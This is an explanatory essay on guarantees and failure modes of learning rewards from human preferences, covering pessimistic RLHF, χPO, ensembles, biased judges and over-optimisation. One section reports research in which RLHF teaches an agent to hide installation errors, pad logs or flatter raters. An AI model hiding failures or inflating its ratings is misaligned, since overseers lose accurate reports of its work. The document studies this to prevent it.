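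In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) study rewards that are weighted sums of known features, and construct cases where the policy with the highest fitted reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1, however many comparisons there are. For example, suppose people have compared A and B thousands of times, and A and C once. C's true reward is 1 lower than A's, but C has a 27% chance of winning that single comparison. If C wins, maximum likelihood gives it the highest reward the model allows, and the policy always chooses C, no matter how many more times people compare A and B.

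Zhu and colleagues avoid this by building a confidence set around the fitted weights and judging each policy by its worst case over the set. They bound regret against the optimal policy, not the reference. With d features and n comparisons, it shrinks as

√((d + log(1/δ))/n)

provided that the data cover the optimal policy. Their experiments use only simulated data. They suggest that the regularisation already used in RLHF could supply the pessimism, but Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, show that a KL penalty is too weak and propose χ² instead.

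A short argument shows why χ² works. Let e² be the fitted reward's mean squared error on the reference policy's answers, after removing a constant for each prompt. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' proof, the true gain over the reference is at least the fitted gain minus e·√χ². For any β > 0, e·√χ² is at most (β/2)·χ² + e²/(2β). Now choose the policy that maximises

fitted gain − (β/2) · χ²

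A policy that copies the reference scores 0, so the best policy's true gain is at least −e²/(2β). With e² = 0.01 and β = 0.1, that policy is at most 0.05 worse than the reference.

KL offers no such protection against rare answers. Suppose the reference gives a certain answer once in 100,000 times. Its true reward is 1 lower than that of every other answer, but r̂ scores it 2 higher. Because the answer is so rare, this error adds only 0.00009 to e². With β = 0.1 and a KL penalty, the trained policy gives this answer 99.98% of the time and loses almost 1 in true reward. With the χ² penalty, it gives the answer about 0.02% of the time.

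### From DPO to χPO

Many developers skip the separate reward model and use *direct preference optimization* (DPO). It relies on the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which can be rearranged to give the reward:

r(x,a) = β · log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) + a constant for each prompt

The constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, so developers can fit the policy directly to the comparisons. DPO still treats the fitted reward as exact.

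Huang and colleagues' algorithm, χPO, changes one line of DPO by replacing log w, where w is the likelihood ratio, with w + log w. This corresponds to penalising both χ² and KL divergence. If one answer becomes 100 times as likely while another's probability stays the same, their fitted rewards differ by 4.6β under DPO and by 103.6β under χPO. χPO therefore requires far stronger evidence for such a large change.

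The guarantee for χPO covers every policy at once. Let C be a policy's *coverage coefficient*, 1 plus its χ² divergence from the reference. χPO's regret against that policy is at most of order

e^(2R_max) · √(C · log(|Π|/δ)/n)

where rewards lie between 0 and R_max, |Π| is the number of policies the model can represent, and β suits the chosen C. The reference covers itself perfectly, with C = 1, so the trained policy is "never much worse than" the reference. This is slightly weaker than the max-min guarantee, which allows no loss at all if the true reward is in the set.

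With 1,000 policies, δ = 0.05 and constants ignored, limiting the loss against the reference to 0.1 takes about 54,000 comparisons if R_max = 1 and about 480 billion if R_max = 5. The number grows so fast because people almost always make the same choice between two answers of very different quality, so it is hard to tell from their choices how large the difference is. Competing with a policy whose C is 100 multiplies the number of comparisons by 100.

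The bound also requires that the policy class contain the best policy for the regularised objective and that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no reward function fits their preferences. Huang and colleagues prove that for general preferences, which can include cycles like this, data that covers one good policy is no longer enough to compete with that policy.

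### Comparisons of other models' answers

χPO's guarantee assumes that the compared answers came from the reference policy. In practice, they often come from other models. The public dataset UltraFeedback, for instance, contains answers from a pool of models including GPT-4, whose output probabilities are not available to the people training a smaller model.

The reference policy may then be poorly covered by the data. If it gives B 10% of the time but the models that generated the data gave B only 0.1% of the time, its coverage coefficient is 10.8 instead of 1. A bound like χPO's then allows a larger loss against the reference, but the max-min guarantee holds regardless of coverage.

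*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) introduces PEPO, which uses an *ensemble*, a group of models trained separately for the same task. PEPO splits the comparisons into separate parts and trains one policy on each with a cautious version of DPO. The final policy gives each answer a probability proportional to the lowest probability that any of these policies assigns it, after a correction for each prompt. An answer that only one policy favours therefore gets little probability.

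Their theorem bounds regret against any policy by a term of order

√(C · e^(R_max) · |X| · |A|² · log(1/δ)/N)

for N comparisons, |X| prompts and |A| possible answers to each, where C now measures coverage by the models that wrote the answers. The bound includes the KL penalty in each policy's score. The reference has no penalty, and the penalty can only lower the trained policy's score, so the bound also limits ordinary baseline regret.

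The theorem applies only to a finite table of prompts and answers, and its requirements grow with the size of the table. With 1,000 prompts, ten possible answers per prompt, C = 1, R_max = 1 and δ = 0.05, keeping the loss to 0.1 requires about 81 million comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms. The theorem also requires an ensemble of 51 policies, whereas the experiments on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters used two or three.

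Those experiments compare the trained models directly with the model they started from. On a benchmark of general instructions, DPO's win rate against the initial model rose for a few passes through the data and then fell sharply, while PEPO's levelled off. The table shows each method's result at its best point in training.

| Initial model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with added imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
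| Llama | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

All three methods won most comparisons with the initial model, even though neither χPO nor DPO with added imitation has a guarantee on this dataset. A win rate does not measure how much worse the answers were when a method lost. The best point in training is also easier to find afterwards than in advance. Barla and colleagues found that stopping DPO when its error on held-out comparisons was lowest did not select the best model. For speed, they applied PEPO's rule word by word instead of to whole answers, which only approximates the policy in the theorem. They leave open whether a similar method can have a guarantee for general policy classes when the data distribution is unknown.

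### Preferences over longer tasks

In robotics or medicine, people compare sequences of actions, and the learner may also have to estimate how the environment responds. With neural networks, searching the whole confidence set of rewards is then intractable. Kang and Oh replace the set with a game like Cheng and colleagues' contest between actor and critic. For each policy, an opponent chooses the reward that minimises

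gain over the reference + λ · (disagreement with r̂)

Disagreement is the average difference between the two rewards' estimates of how much better one recorded trajectory is than another. The policy maximises its gain under the opponent's choice.

An exact solution of this game has a baseline guarantee for nearly the same reason as Cheng and colleagues' method. Here, however, the true reward may incur a penalty, so the policy's true gain is only guaranteed to be at least −λ times the disagreement between r̂ and the true reward. If λ = 10 and the disagreement is 0.02, the policy is at most 0.2 worse than the reference.

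Kang and Oh instead prove a bound against the optimal policy. It requires λ to be larger than the greatest ratio between a trajectory's likelihood under the optimal policy and its likelihood under the reference. If the optimal policy is twice as likely as the reference to take the recorded action at each of 20 steps, the ratio is about a million. A λ that large would make the baseline guarantee useless unless r̂ were almost perfect.

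A neural version, APPO, was tested on simulated robot-arm tasks with 500 or 1,000 preference comparisons, labelled by a program that knew the true reward. APPO had the best average rank of five methods, but the results varied widely. With 500 comparisons, it pressed a button behind a wall in 64% of attempts, while a simpler method succeeded in less than 1%. On a sweeping task, APPO succeeded in 27% of attempts and the simpler method in 87%. The tests compared APPO with other algorithms, so they do not show whether it did at least as well as the policy that collected the data.

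Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LEASE*, bound baseline regret directly. Their limit is

ξ + (1 + C)/(1 − γ) · (reward error)

where ξ is the loss that the offline learning algorithm would allow with a known reward, and the reward error shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. C is the average error of r̂ on the new policy's behaviour divided by its average error on the recorded behaviour, ignoring signs.

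This C can be very large even when the data look adequate. Suppose r̂ is 0.2 too high for half the recorded actions and 0.198 too low for the other half. The errors nearly cancel, so their average is 0.001. A new policy that takes only the overrated actions has an average error of 0.2, so C is 200. Calculating C requires the true reward, and LEASE does not limit C by taking a worst case over rewards. A user can therefore learn from the theorem what can go wrong, but not whether a given policy is safe.

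LEASE is mainly meant to save human effort. It generates new trajectories with a learned model of the environment and labels pairs of them with an ensemble of three reward models, keeping only labels that are confident and consistent. Liu, Li and colleagues tested it with 100 comparisons on simulated walking and running tasks, scoring random behaviour as 0 and expert performance as 100. With one offline algorithm, it averaged 64.4, almost the same as the 64.5 with 2,000 comparisons and no generated data. With another, it averaged 66.4, well below the 77.9 with 2,000 comparisons.

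### The cost of judging only the whole

A comparison between two trajectories does not show which step made the difference. Ren and Xie calculate how this affects regret. Their algorithm, also a pessimistic actor-critic method, learns from one score for each trajectory. Its regret against the best policy in its class is at most of order H²·√(C/n), where H is the number of steps and C is the largest ratio between the two policies' rates of visiting any state-action pair. Bounding C is a milder condition than Kang and Oh's, because these ratios need not multiply over a trajectory. If the algorithm learns from comparisons instead of scores, the bound depends on H and C in the same way but has extra constants for how noisy the choices are.

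For a 24-hour task with a reward of up to 1 per hour, coming within 2.4 of the best return takes about 57,600 · C scored trajectories, ignoring constants and logarithms. Ren and Xie prove that no algorithm given only total scores can improve on the H² factor. They attribute one factor of H in the amount of data needed to the lack of step-by-step rewards.

The result depends on the return being a sum. If a trajectory counts as a success only when all 24 steps are right, the problem resembles a combination lock, and nearly every recorded attempt may fail. Ren and Xie construct such problems in which getting within 1/8 of the best success rate takes at least 4.2 million trajectories, even though the data cover each correct step well. An agent can still match the baseline by copying it, so the barrier applies only to improving on it. The paper is theoretical and includes no experiments.

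### Cloning first, then asking for preferences

The methods above learn from a fixed set of comparisons. Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, clone an expert first and then ask for comparisons while the agent acts. Their algorithm, BRIDGE, draws a confidence set around the cloned policy and tries only policies inside it. It compares pairs that it expects to be informative, and removes policies that the answers show to be worse. With n demonstrations and T rounds of comparison, its total regret is at most of order

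√T · √(log(1 + T/n)) + √T/√(n·γ_min)

up to logarithms, where γ_min is the expert's lowest probability of visiting any state-action pair that it ever visits. For a fixed T, the bound tends to zero as the number of demonstrations grows.

This bound is on regret against the best policy, but the theorem assumes that the expert is the best policy, so it also bounds regret against the baseline. The comparisons therefore help to recover the expert's behavior rather than surpass it. The confidence set shrinks slowly. With 25 states, 4 actions, 20 steps, δ = 0.05 and γ_min = 0.01, by the formula, the set excludes no policy until there are roughly ten million demonstrations.

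In two small discrete problems and two simulated robot tasks, BRIDGE had lower total regret than either cloning alone or learning from comparisons alone. Macuglia and colleagues also varied the size of the confidence set. A large set gave the search little guidance, while a very small one could exclude the expert's policy, which would invalidate the guarantee.

### What is lost with an ensemble

For neural reward models, developers often use an ensemble in place of a confidence set. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the common ways of combining the members' scores for an answer all follow from one formula:

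cautious reward = −β · log(average of e^(−r/β) over the members)

When β is very large, this approaches the average of the members' scores. As β shrinks to zero, it approaches the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it equals the average minus 1/(2β) times the variance, which is another common rule.

Suppose eight members give an answer a score of 1 and two give it −1.

| β | Exact formula | Average minus variance/(2β) |
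|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | −0.23 | −0.11 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.96 |

In the last row, the approximation gives a score far below any member's. The variance estimate is also unreliable for small ensembles. Hahami and colleagues put its typical relative error at 71% for five members.

Another difficulty is that comparisons determine rewards only up to an added constant, which may differ between members. Suppose member 1 scores answer A at 0 and answer B at 1, while member 2 scores A at 6 and B at 4. The lowest score is 0 for A and 1 for B, so B looks better in the worst case, even though member 2 scores it 2 points below A.

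Subtracting each member's average score for the reference policy removes the constants. If the reference gives A 90% of the time, member 1's adjusted scores are −0.1 for A and 0.9 for B, and member 2's are 0.2 and −1.8. The lowest adjusted scores are then −0.1 for A and −1.8 for B. PEPO makes a similar correction, using the answers in its dataset.

Even after this correction, taking the lowest score for each answer does not give the exact max-min guarantee. The max-min rule scores a whole policy under one member at a time, so the reference is guaranteed a score of 0 and the agent keeps it. Taking the lowest score for each answer can use a different member for each one, which lowers the reference's score to −0.27. Always choosing A has a worst-case score of −0.1, so the agent switches to A. If member 1 is right, the agent is then 0.1 worse than the reference.

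Finally, an ensemble contains only a few of the rewards that could explain the data, and we can't say with 95% probability that the true reward lies within its range. Members trained on the same comparisons may make the same mistakes, which would make their agreement misleading. Hahami and colleagues also note that standard training records a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same choice, which makes the reward model's confidence less reliable. They recommend training on the strength of each preference instead.

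## When human judgments misstate the true reward

The guarantees for learned rewards assume that the true reward is in the confidence set, or close to the fitted reward. This assumption can fail if people consistently prefer the worse of two answers, because the set then shrinks around the wrong reward as data accumulate. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) cites Hosking and colleagues, who argue that people rate assertive answers too highly.

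Suppose A is a correct answer with a caveat and B is a confident wrong one. The reference policy gives A 90% of the time. B's true reward is 0.5 lower than A's, but its confident tone raises its apparent reward by 1. Judges therefore behave as if B were better by 0.5 and choose it 62% of the time. The table shows the result of applying the max-min rule to their choices.

| Comparisons won by B | Approximate 95% interval for B's advantage | How often the new policy gives B | Supposedly guaranteed gain | True gain |
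|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | −0.86 to 1.67 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 62 of 100 | 0.09 to 0.89 | 100% | 0.08 | −0.45 |
| 6,225 of 10,000 | 0.46 to 0.54 | 100% | 0.41 | −0.45 |

With ten comparisons, the agent is too uncertain to change anything, so it does no harm, but with 10,000 it is almost certain that a change is an improvement when the change actually lowers the true reward.

### Why more comparisons cannot settle the question

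The comparisons reveal only the sum of B's true advantage and the judges' bias toward B. Judges would choose B 62% of the time if it were better by 0.5 and they had no bias, and also if it were worse by 0.5 and they had a bias of 1. The data have the same distribution in both cases, so any learning algorithm returns the policy "always B" equally often. That policy is worse than the baseline in the second case, so an algorithm that may fall below the baseline with probability at most δ can return it with probability at most δ, even when B is better.

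Human comparisons can justify a policy only if the policy is no worse than the baseline under every combination of reward and human bias that fits the comparisons. If the bias could be anything, every reward would fit, and the agent could only match the baseline.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a similar result for an observer who watches people's choices. A simulated user repeatedly picks one of several options and learns which succeed. A biased user perceives a success as a success with probability u, and a failure as a success with probability v. An option that succeeds with probability μ therefore seems to succeed with probability uμ + v(1 − μ). An unbiased user whose options had those success rates would choose identically. For example, with u = 0.2 and v = 0.8, options that succeed 90% and 40% of the time seem to succeed 26% and 56% of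 the time, so the user learns to prefer the worse one. In simulations, classifiers that saw up to 800 choices per user could not tell biased users from unbiased ones, and were right 50% of the time.

### Noise, blind spots and disagreement

Random mistakes are much less serious. If judges toss a coin 20% of the time, an answer whose true reward is higher by 1 wins 68% of comparisons instead of 73%. The fitted difference shrinks from 1 to 0.78 but keeps its sign, and more data make it easier to tell which answer is better.

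Judges also differ in reliability, which Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) estimate along with the reward in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*. In their model, a judge's reliability multiplies the difference in reward, so a judge with reliability 0.5 treats a difference of 1 as 0.5, and one with negative reliability tends to pick the worse answer. If nothing were known about reliability, reversing the sign of every reliability and every reward would leave all the choices unchanged. The researchers rule out this reversal by fixing part of the formula for reliability in advance. They can then compute confidence intervals for rewards and choose the answer with the highest lower limit. The intervals are valid only if the fixed part is right and all judges share one true reward.

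People may also be unable to see what they are judging. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. People see only a log, and if it is empty, they have to guess whether the agent did nothing or hid a failure. Suppose an attempt succeeds half the time, and the reward is 5 for a working installation, −5 for a visible failure, −6 for a hidden failure and 0 for no attempt. Let p be the probability that people assign to a hidden failure when the log is empty.

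| Behaviour | True average reward | Apparent reward if p = 0.1 | Apparent reward if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try, and show errors | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Try, and hide errors | −0.5 | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| Do not try | 0 | −0.6 | −5.4 |

If people are trusting, RLHF teaches the agent to hide errors, which leaves it 0.5 below a baseline that shows them. Distrust can also do harm. In another example from the paper, people suspect that an agent with a short log has skipped the work, so it learns to produce long logs that nobody wants to read.

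Lang and colleagues prove that RLHF can go wrong in only two ways when the state fully determines what people see. If RLHF and the true reward favour different policies, the RLHF policy either makes people overestimate its reward more than they would overestimate the best policy's, or sacrifices true reward so that people underestimate its reward less.

Disagreement among judges can mislead the agent even when every judge is right about their own preferences. Suppose answer B is better than answer A by 1 unit of reward for 70% of people and worse by 3 for the rest, so that its average advantage is −0.2. Members of the majority choose B 73% of the time and members of the minority 5% of the time, so B wins 53% of all comparisons. A single Bradley–Terry model would estimate that B is better by 0.10, which has the wrong sign because each comparison counts the same however strongly the person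 prefers the answer they chose. If the agent moves from giving B 10% of the time to always giving it, each member of the majority gains 0.9 on average and each member of the minority loses 2.7.

Even a correct average would not protect the minority. If their loss from B were 2 instead of 3, B would be better on average by 0.1, but they would still fall far below their baseline. Wang and colleagues define the true reward as an average over users, so a policy can satisfy a guarantee for that reward and still leave a minority much worse off.

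The trained agent may also change the judges. An unknown constant added to the ratings cancels from baseline regret only if it is the same for both policies. If an agent flatters people so that they rate everything it does 0.3 higher, a policy that is 0.2 worse than the baseline will seem 0.1 better. Ratings collected before training cannot reveal this effect if the baseline does not flatter anyone. Kosoy's protocol uses the user's own forecasts to try to limit such corruption, but most models of human feedback leave the corruption out. Lang and colleagues, for example, mention an AI that manages someone's savings and falsely reports that they are growing, but exclude such cases from their analysis.

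### Low error with high regret

A reward model can also be accurate on nearly all the data and still produce a bad policy. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) proves that a low enough expected error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed error, regret can still be high under some data distributions.

The guarantee depends on how well the data covers the possible answers. If every answer has probability at least p in the data, an average error of ε in the fitted reward means an error of at most ε/p on any single answer. The policy with the highest fitted reward is then at most 2ε/p worse than the baseline. With ε = 0.001 and p = 0.05, this bound is 0.04. But a language model can write answers with probabilities below one in a billion, and with the same ε the bound would then exceed 2 million.

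Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems remain when a penalty keeps the policy close to the reference. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give a formula for calculating how much such a penalty helps. If r̂ is the fitted reward and β the weight of the KL penalty, the best policy for the penalised objective has

true gain = Cov( r, e^(r̂/β) / E[e^(r̂/β)] )

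for each prompt, with the covariance and the average taken over the reference policy's answers. The gain is positive if the answers that training makes more likely tend to be the truly better ones.

Suppose the reference policy gives a dull answer 90% of the time, a good one 9.99% and a harmful one 0.01%. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and −1. The reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the harmful answer a 2, so its average error over the reference policy's answers is only 0.0003.

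| KL weight β | Probability of the harmful answer | Gain according to the reward model | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06% | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 0.2 | 12% | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 96% | 1.86 | −1.01 |

A moderate penalty produces a real improvement here. But the designer sees only the third column, where the weakest penalty looks best.

When the error affects common answers, no penalty of this kind turns the loss into a gain. In the example of the confident wrong answer, the covariance is negative for every β. With β = 0.5 the agent gives B 23% of the time and loses 0.07, and with β = 0.1 it gives B 94% of the time and loses 0.42. Wang and colleagues write that KL regularisation limits the damage but "does not repair the proxy itself".

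The formula describes the exact optimum, which actual training may never reach. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove for a simplified model of training that wrong scores have little effect for a limited time if the affected answers are rare enough at the start. The limit on their initial probability shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so a harmful answer that goes unnoticed in a short run might take over in a long one. They also show that some errors help. For instance, scoring a common but mediocre answer too low can stop training from settling on it.

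### How good the proxy has to be

Reward models are often judged by how often they rank two answers correctly. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) show that where the ranking errors occur matters more than average accuracy. They place answers on a quality scale from 0 to 1, with the reference policy averaging 0.5, and calculate how good a model becomes when it trains on a misranked version of the scale.

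If the proxy only reverses the order of the best 10% of answers, then by their formula a model with almost no KL penalty settles at about 0.9, still well above the reference. If the proxy instead swaps the best 1% with the worst 1%, it ranks 96% of pairs correctly, but that doesn't guarantee that the trained model will stay above the reference. The model averages 0.81 at β = 0.1 but only 0.36 at β = 0.01.

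Wang and colleagues tested how proxy quality affects training. They trained a language model with half a billion parameters using three proxy reward models, and measured the results with a separate "gold" reward model. The proxies agreed with the gold model on 73.6%, 85.7% and 95.2% of 5,000 pairs of answers. Over-optimisation, in which the gold score falls while the proxy score rises, was greatest with the weakest proxy. With the strongest, all the training methods gave similar results.

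In the main experiment, which used the middle proxy, all nine methods had a higher gold score at their peak than the starting model. Two standard algorithms, PPO and GRPO, gained 1.20 and 1.27. A method that maximised the worst-case reward gained 0.79, and the researchers' own method, DRRO, gained 1.43. Several methods' gold scores flattened or declined afterwards, so these peak gains do not show that a complete run improves the model.

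The gold score also comes from a model, which the researchers used to label the training data for the middle proxy. The 85.7% therefore measures how well one model imitates another. If both had learned to favour confident wrong answers, they would still agree often, and the gold score would rise as the answers got worse.

Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence from a more independent measure. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on scores from *rubrics*, lists of criteria that GPT-4.1 wrote for each prompt. On medical questions, GPT-4.1 judged the untrained model's answers better than a stronger model's 10.8% of the time. This rose to 21.7% after training on the initial rubrics and 34.4% after training on rubrics that distinguished between very good answers. Since GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics, its judgments might have been biased towards its own criteria. But scores on a medical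 benchmark with criteria from experts also rose, from 0.17 to 0.30 with the initial rubrics and 0.35 with the later ones.

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review by Muslimani and Taylor, which found that fewer than half of the preference-based algorithms proposed between 2012 and 2024 had been tested with people other than their authors. Simulated judges usually make random mistakes, which more data can correct, but not systematic ones.

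### Allowing for bias in the confidence set

The simplest remedy is to enlarge the set of plausible rewards. If the designer knows that the judges' bias is at most 1, the interval from 10,000 comparisons widens from 0.46–0.54 to between −0.54 and 1.54. The max-min policy then goes back to giving B 10% of the time, and the baseline guarantee holds again. But B would have to win more than 73% of comparisons before the agent could give it more often, even with unlimited data. The designer also cannot learn the size of the bias from the comparisons. Asking experts to check a sample of answers would reveal only the mistakes that experts recognise.

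The set of plausible rewards must also be paired with the right objective. DRRO uses such a set too, but it minimises the worst-case shortfall against the best policy under each reward. As uncertainty grows, its exact solution approaches equal probabilities for all answers instead of returning to the baseline. In the example, it would give B half the time and lose 0.2.

When groups have different preferences, the agent can consider the worst case over groups as well as rewards. The policy with the best worst case then leaves no group worse off than under the baseline, provided each group's confidence set contains its true reward. But when 70% of people prefer B and 30% prefer A, any change from the baseline hurts someone, so the agent has to keep the baseline unless it can tell which group a user belongs to and answer accordingly. The agent also needs enough data from each group, and it takes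 a random sample of about 10,000 comparisons to get 100 from a group that makes up 1% of judges.

### Asking for other kinds of evidence

Another approach is to model what people believe when they judge. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations where ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy. Their corrected method found the best policy in three. In the fourth, the feedback was not enough to identify the true reward. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was ready to hide errors, so people's comparisons determine only an average value for the two cases. One of the three successes had the same ambiguity, and the researchers attributed that success to luck. If no ambiguity remains, small errors in the model of people's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred reward. But the designer has to know those beliefs fairly well, and they differ from person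 to person.

An experiment can sometimes identify biased users when observation alone cannot. Biechy and colleagues study users with confirmation bias, who are more likely to dismiss a failure if they already expect success. They propose a test that makes an option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user soon gives it up, while a biased user keeps choosing it. In simulations, 16 forced failures were enough to separate the two types well. The test can fail for the kind of bias in their earlier theorem, where perception does not depend on belief. They also consider 16 failures in a row far too disruptive for real users, and say that fabricating outcomes should be prohibited.

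*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts with a written proxy reward and corrects it using human comparisons between the behaviour of the reference policy and a policy trained on the current proxy. This focuses human effort on where optimisation has changed behaviour. Total regret grows as √T if the true return is a weighted sum of known features and the comparisons are informative enough. If people misjudge the comparisons, the repaired reward will contain the same mistakes.

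### Treating the person as a partner

*Assistance games* model the person as a participant who acts for a reason. In the version that Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, the person knows what they currently want in each round and takes an action. The assistant sees only that action and responds, and both then receive the same reward. The person therefore acts both to earn reward directly and to tell the assistant what to do.

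The researchers compare the pair with the best joint policy, which gives each partner a fixed rule. There are too many joint policies to search, and the researchers prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can approach more than a fraction 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best policy's reward. Their algorithms reach that fraction with total regret of order T^(3/4) over T rounds. If the partners agree beforehand on a code that translates sequences of human actions into policies for the assistant, the regret falls to order √T. No algorithm can do better than √T, apart from logarithmic factors.

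If each partner has ten possible actions and the other constants are set to 1, the T^(3/4) bound is uninformative until about 10¹⁴ rounds, and the √T bound until about 3 billion.

Even with these bounds, a person might do worse with the assistant than without it. If the best joint policy earns 0.9 per round, the bounds guarantee about 0.57 in the long run, but the person might be able to earn 0.6 alone.

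The model also avoids the problem of biased judgments, because the assistant observes the true reward after every round and the person follows a prescribed learning algorithm. The person's wants may change from round to round, but the sequence of wants must be fixed before the game begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on learning to assist when those wants can depend on earlier rounds, as they would if the assistant influenced them.
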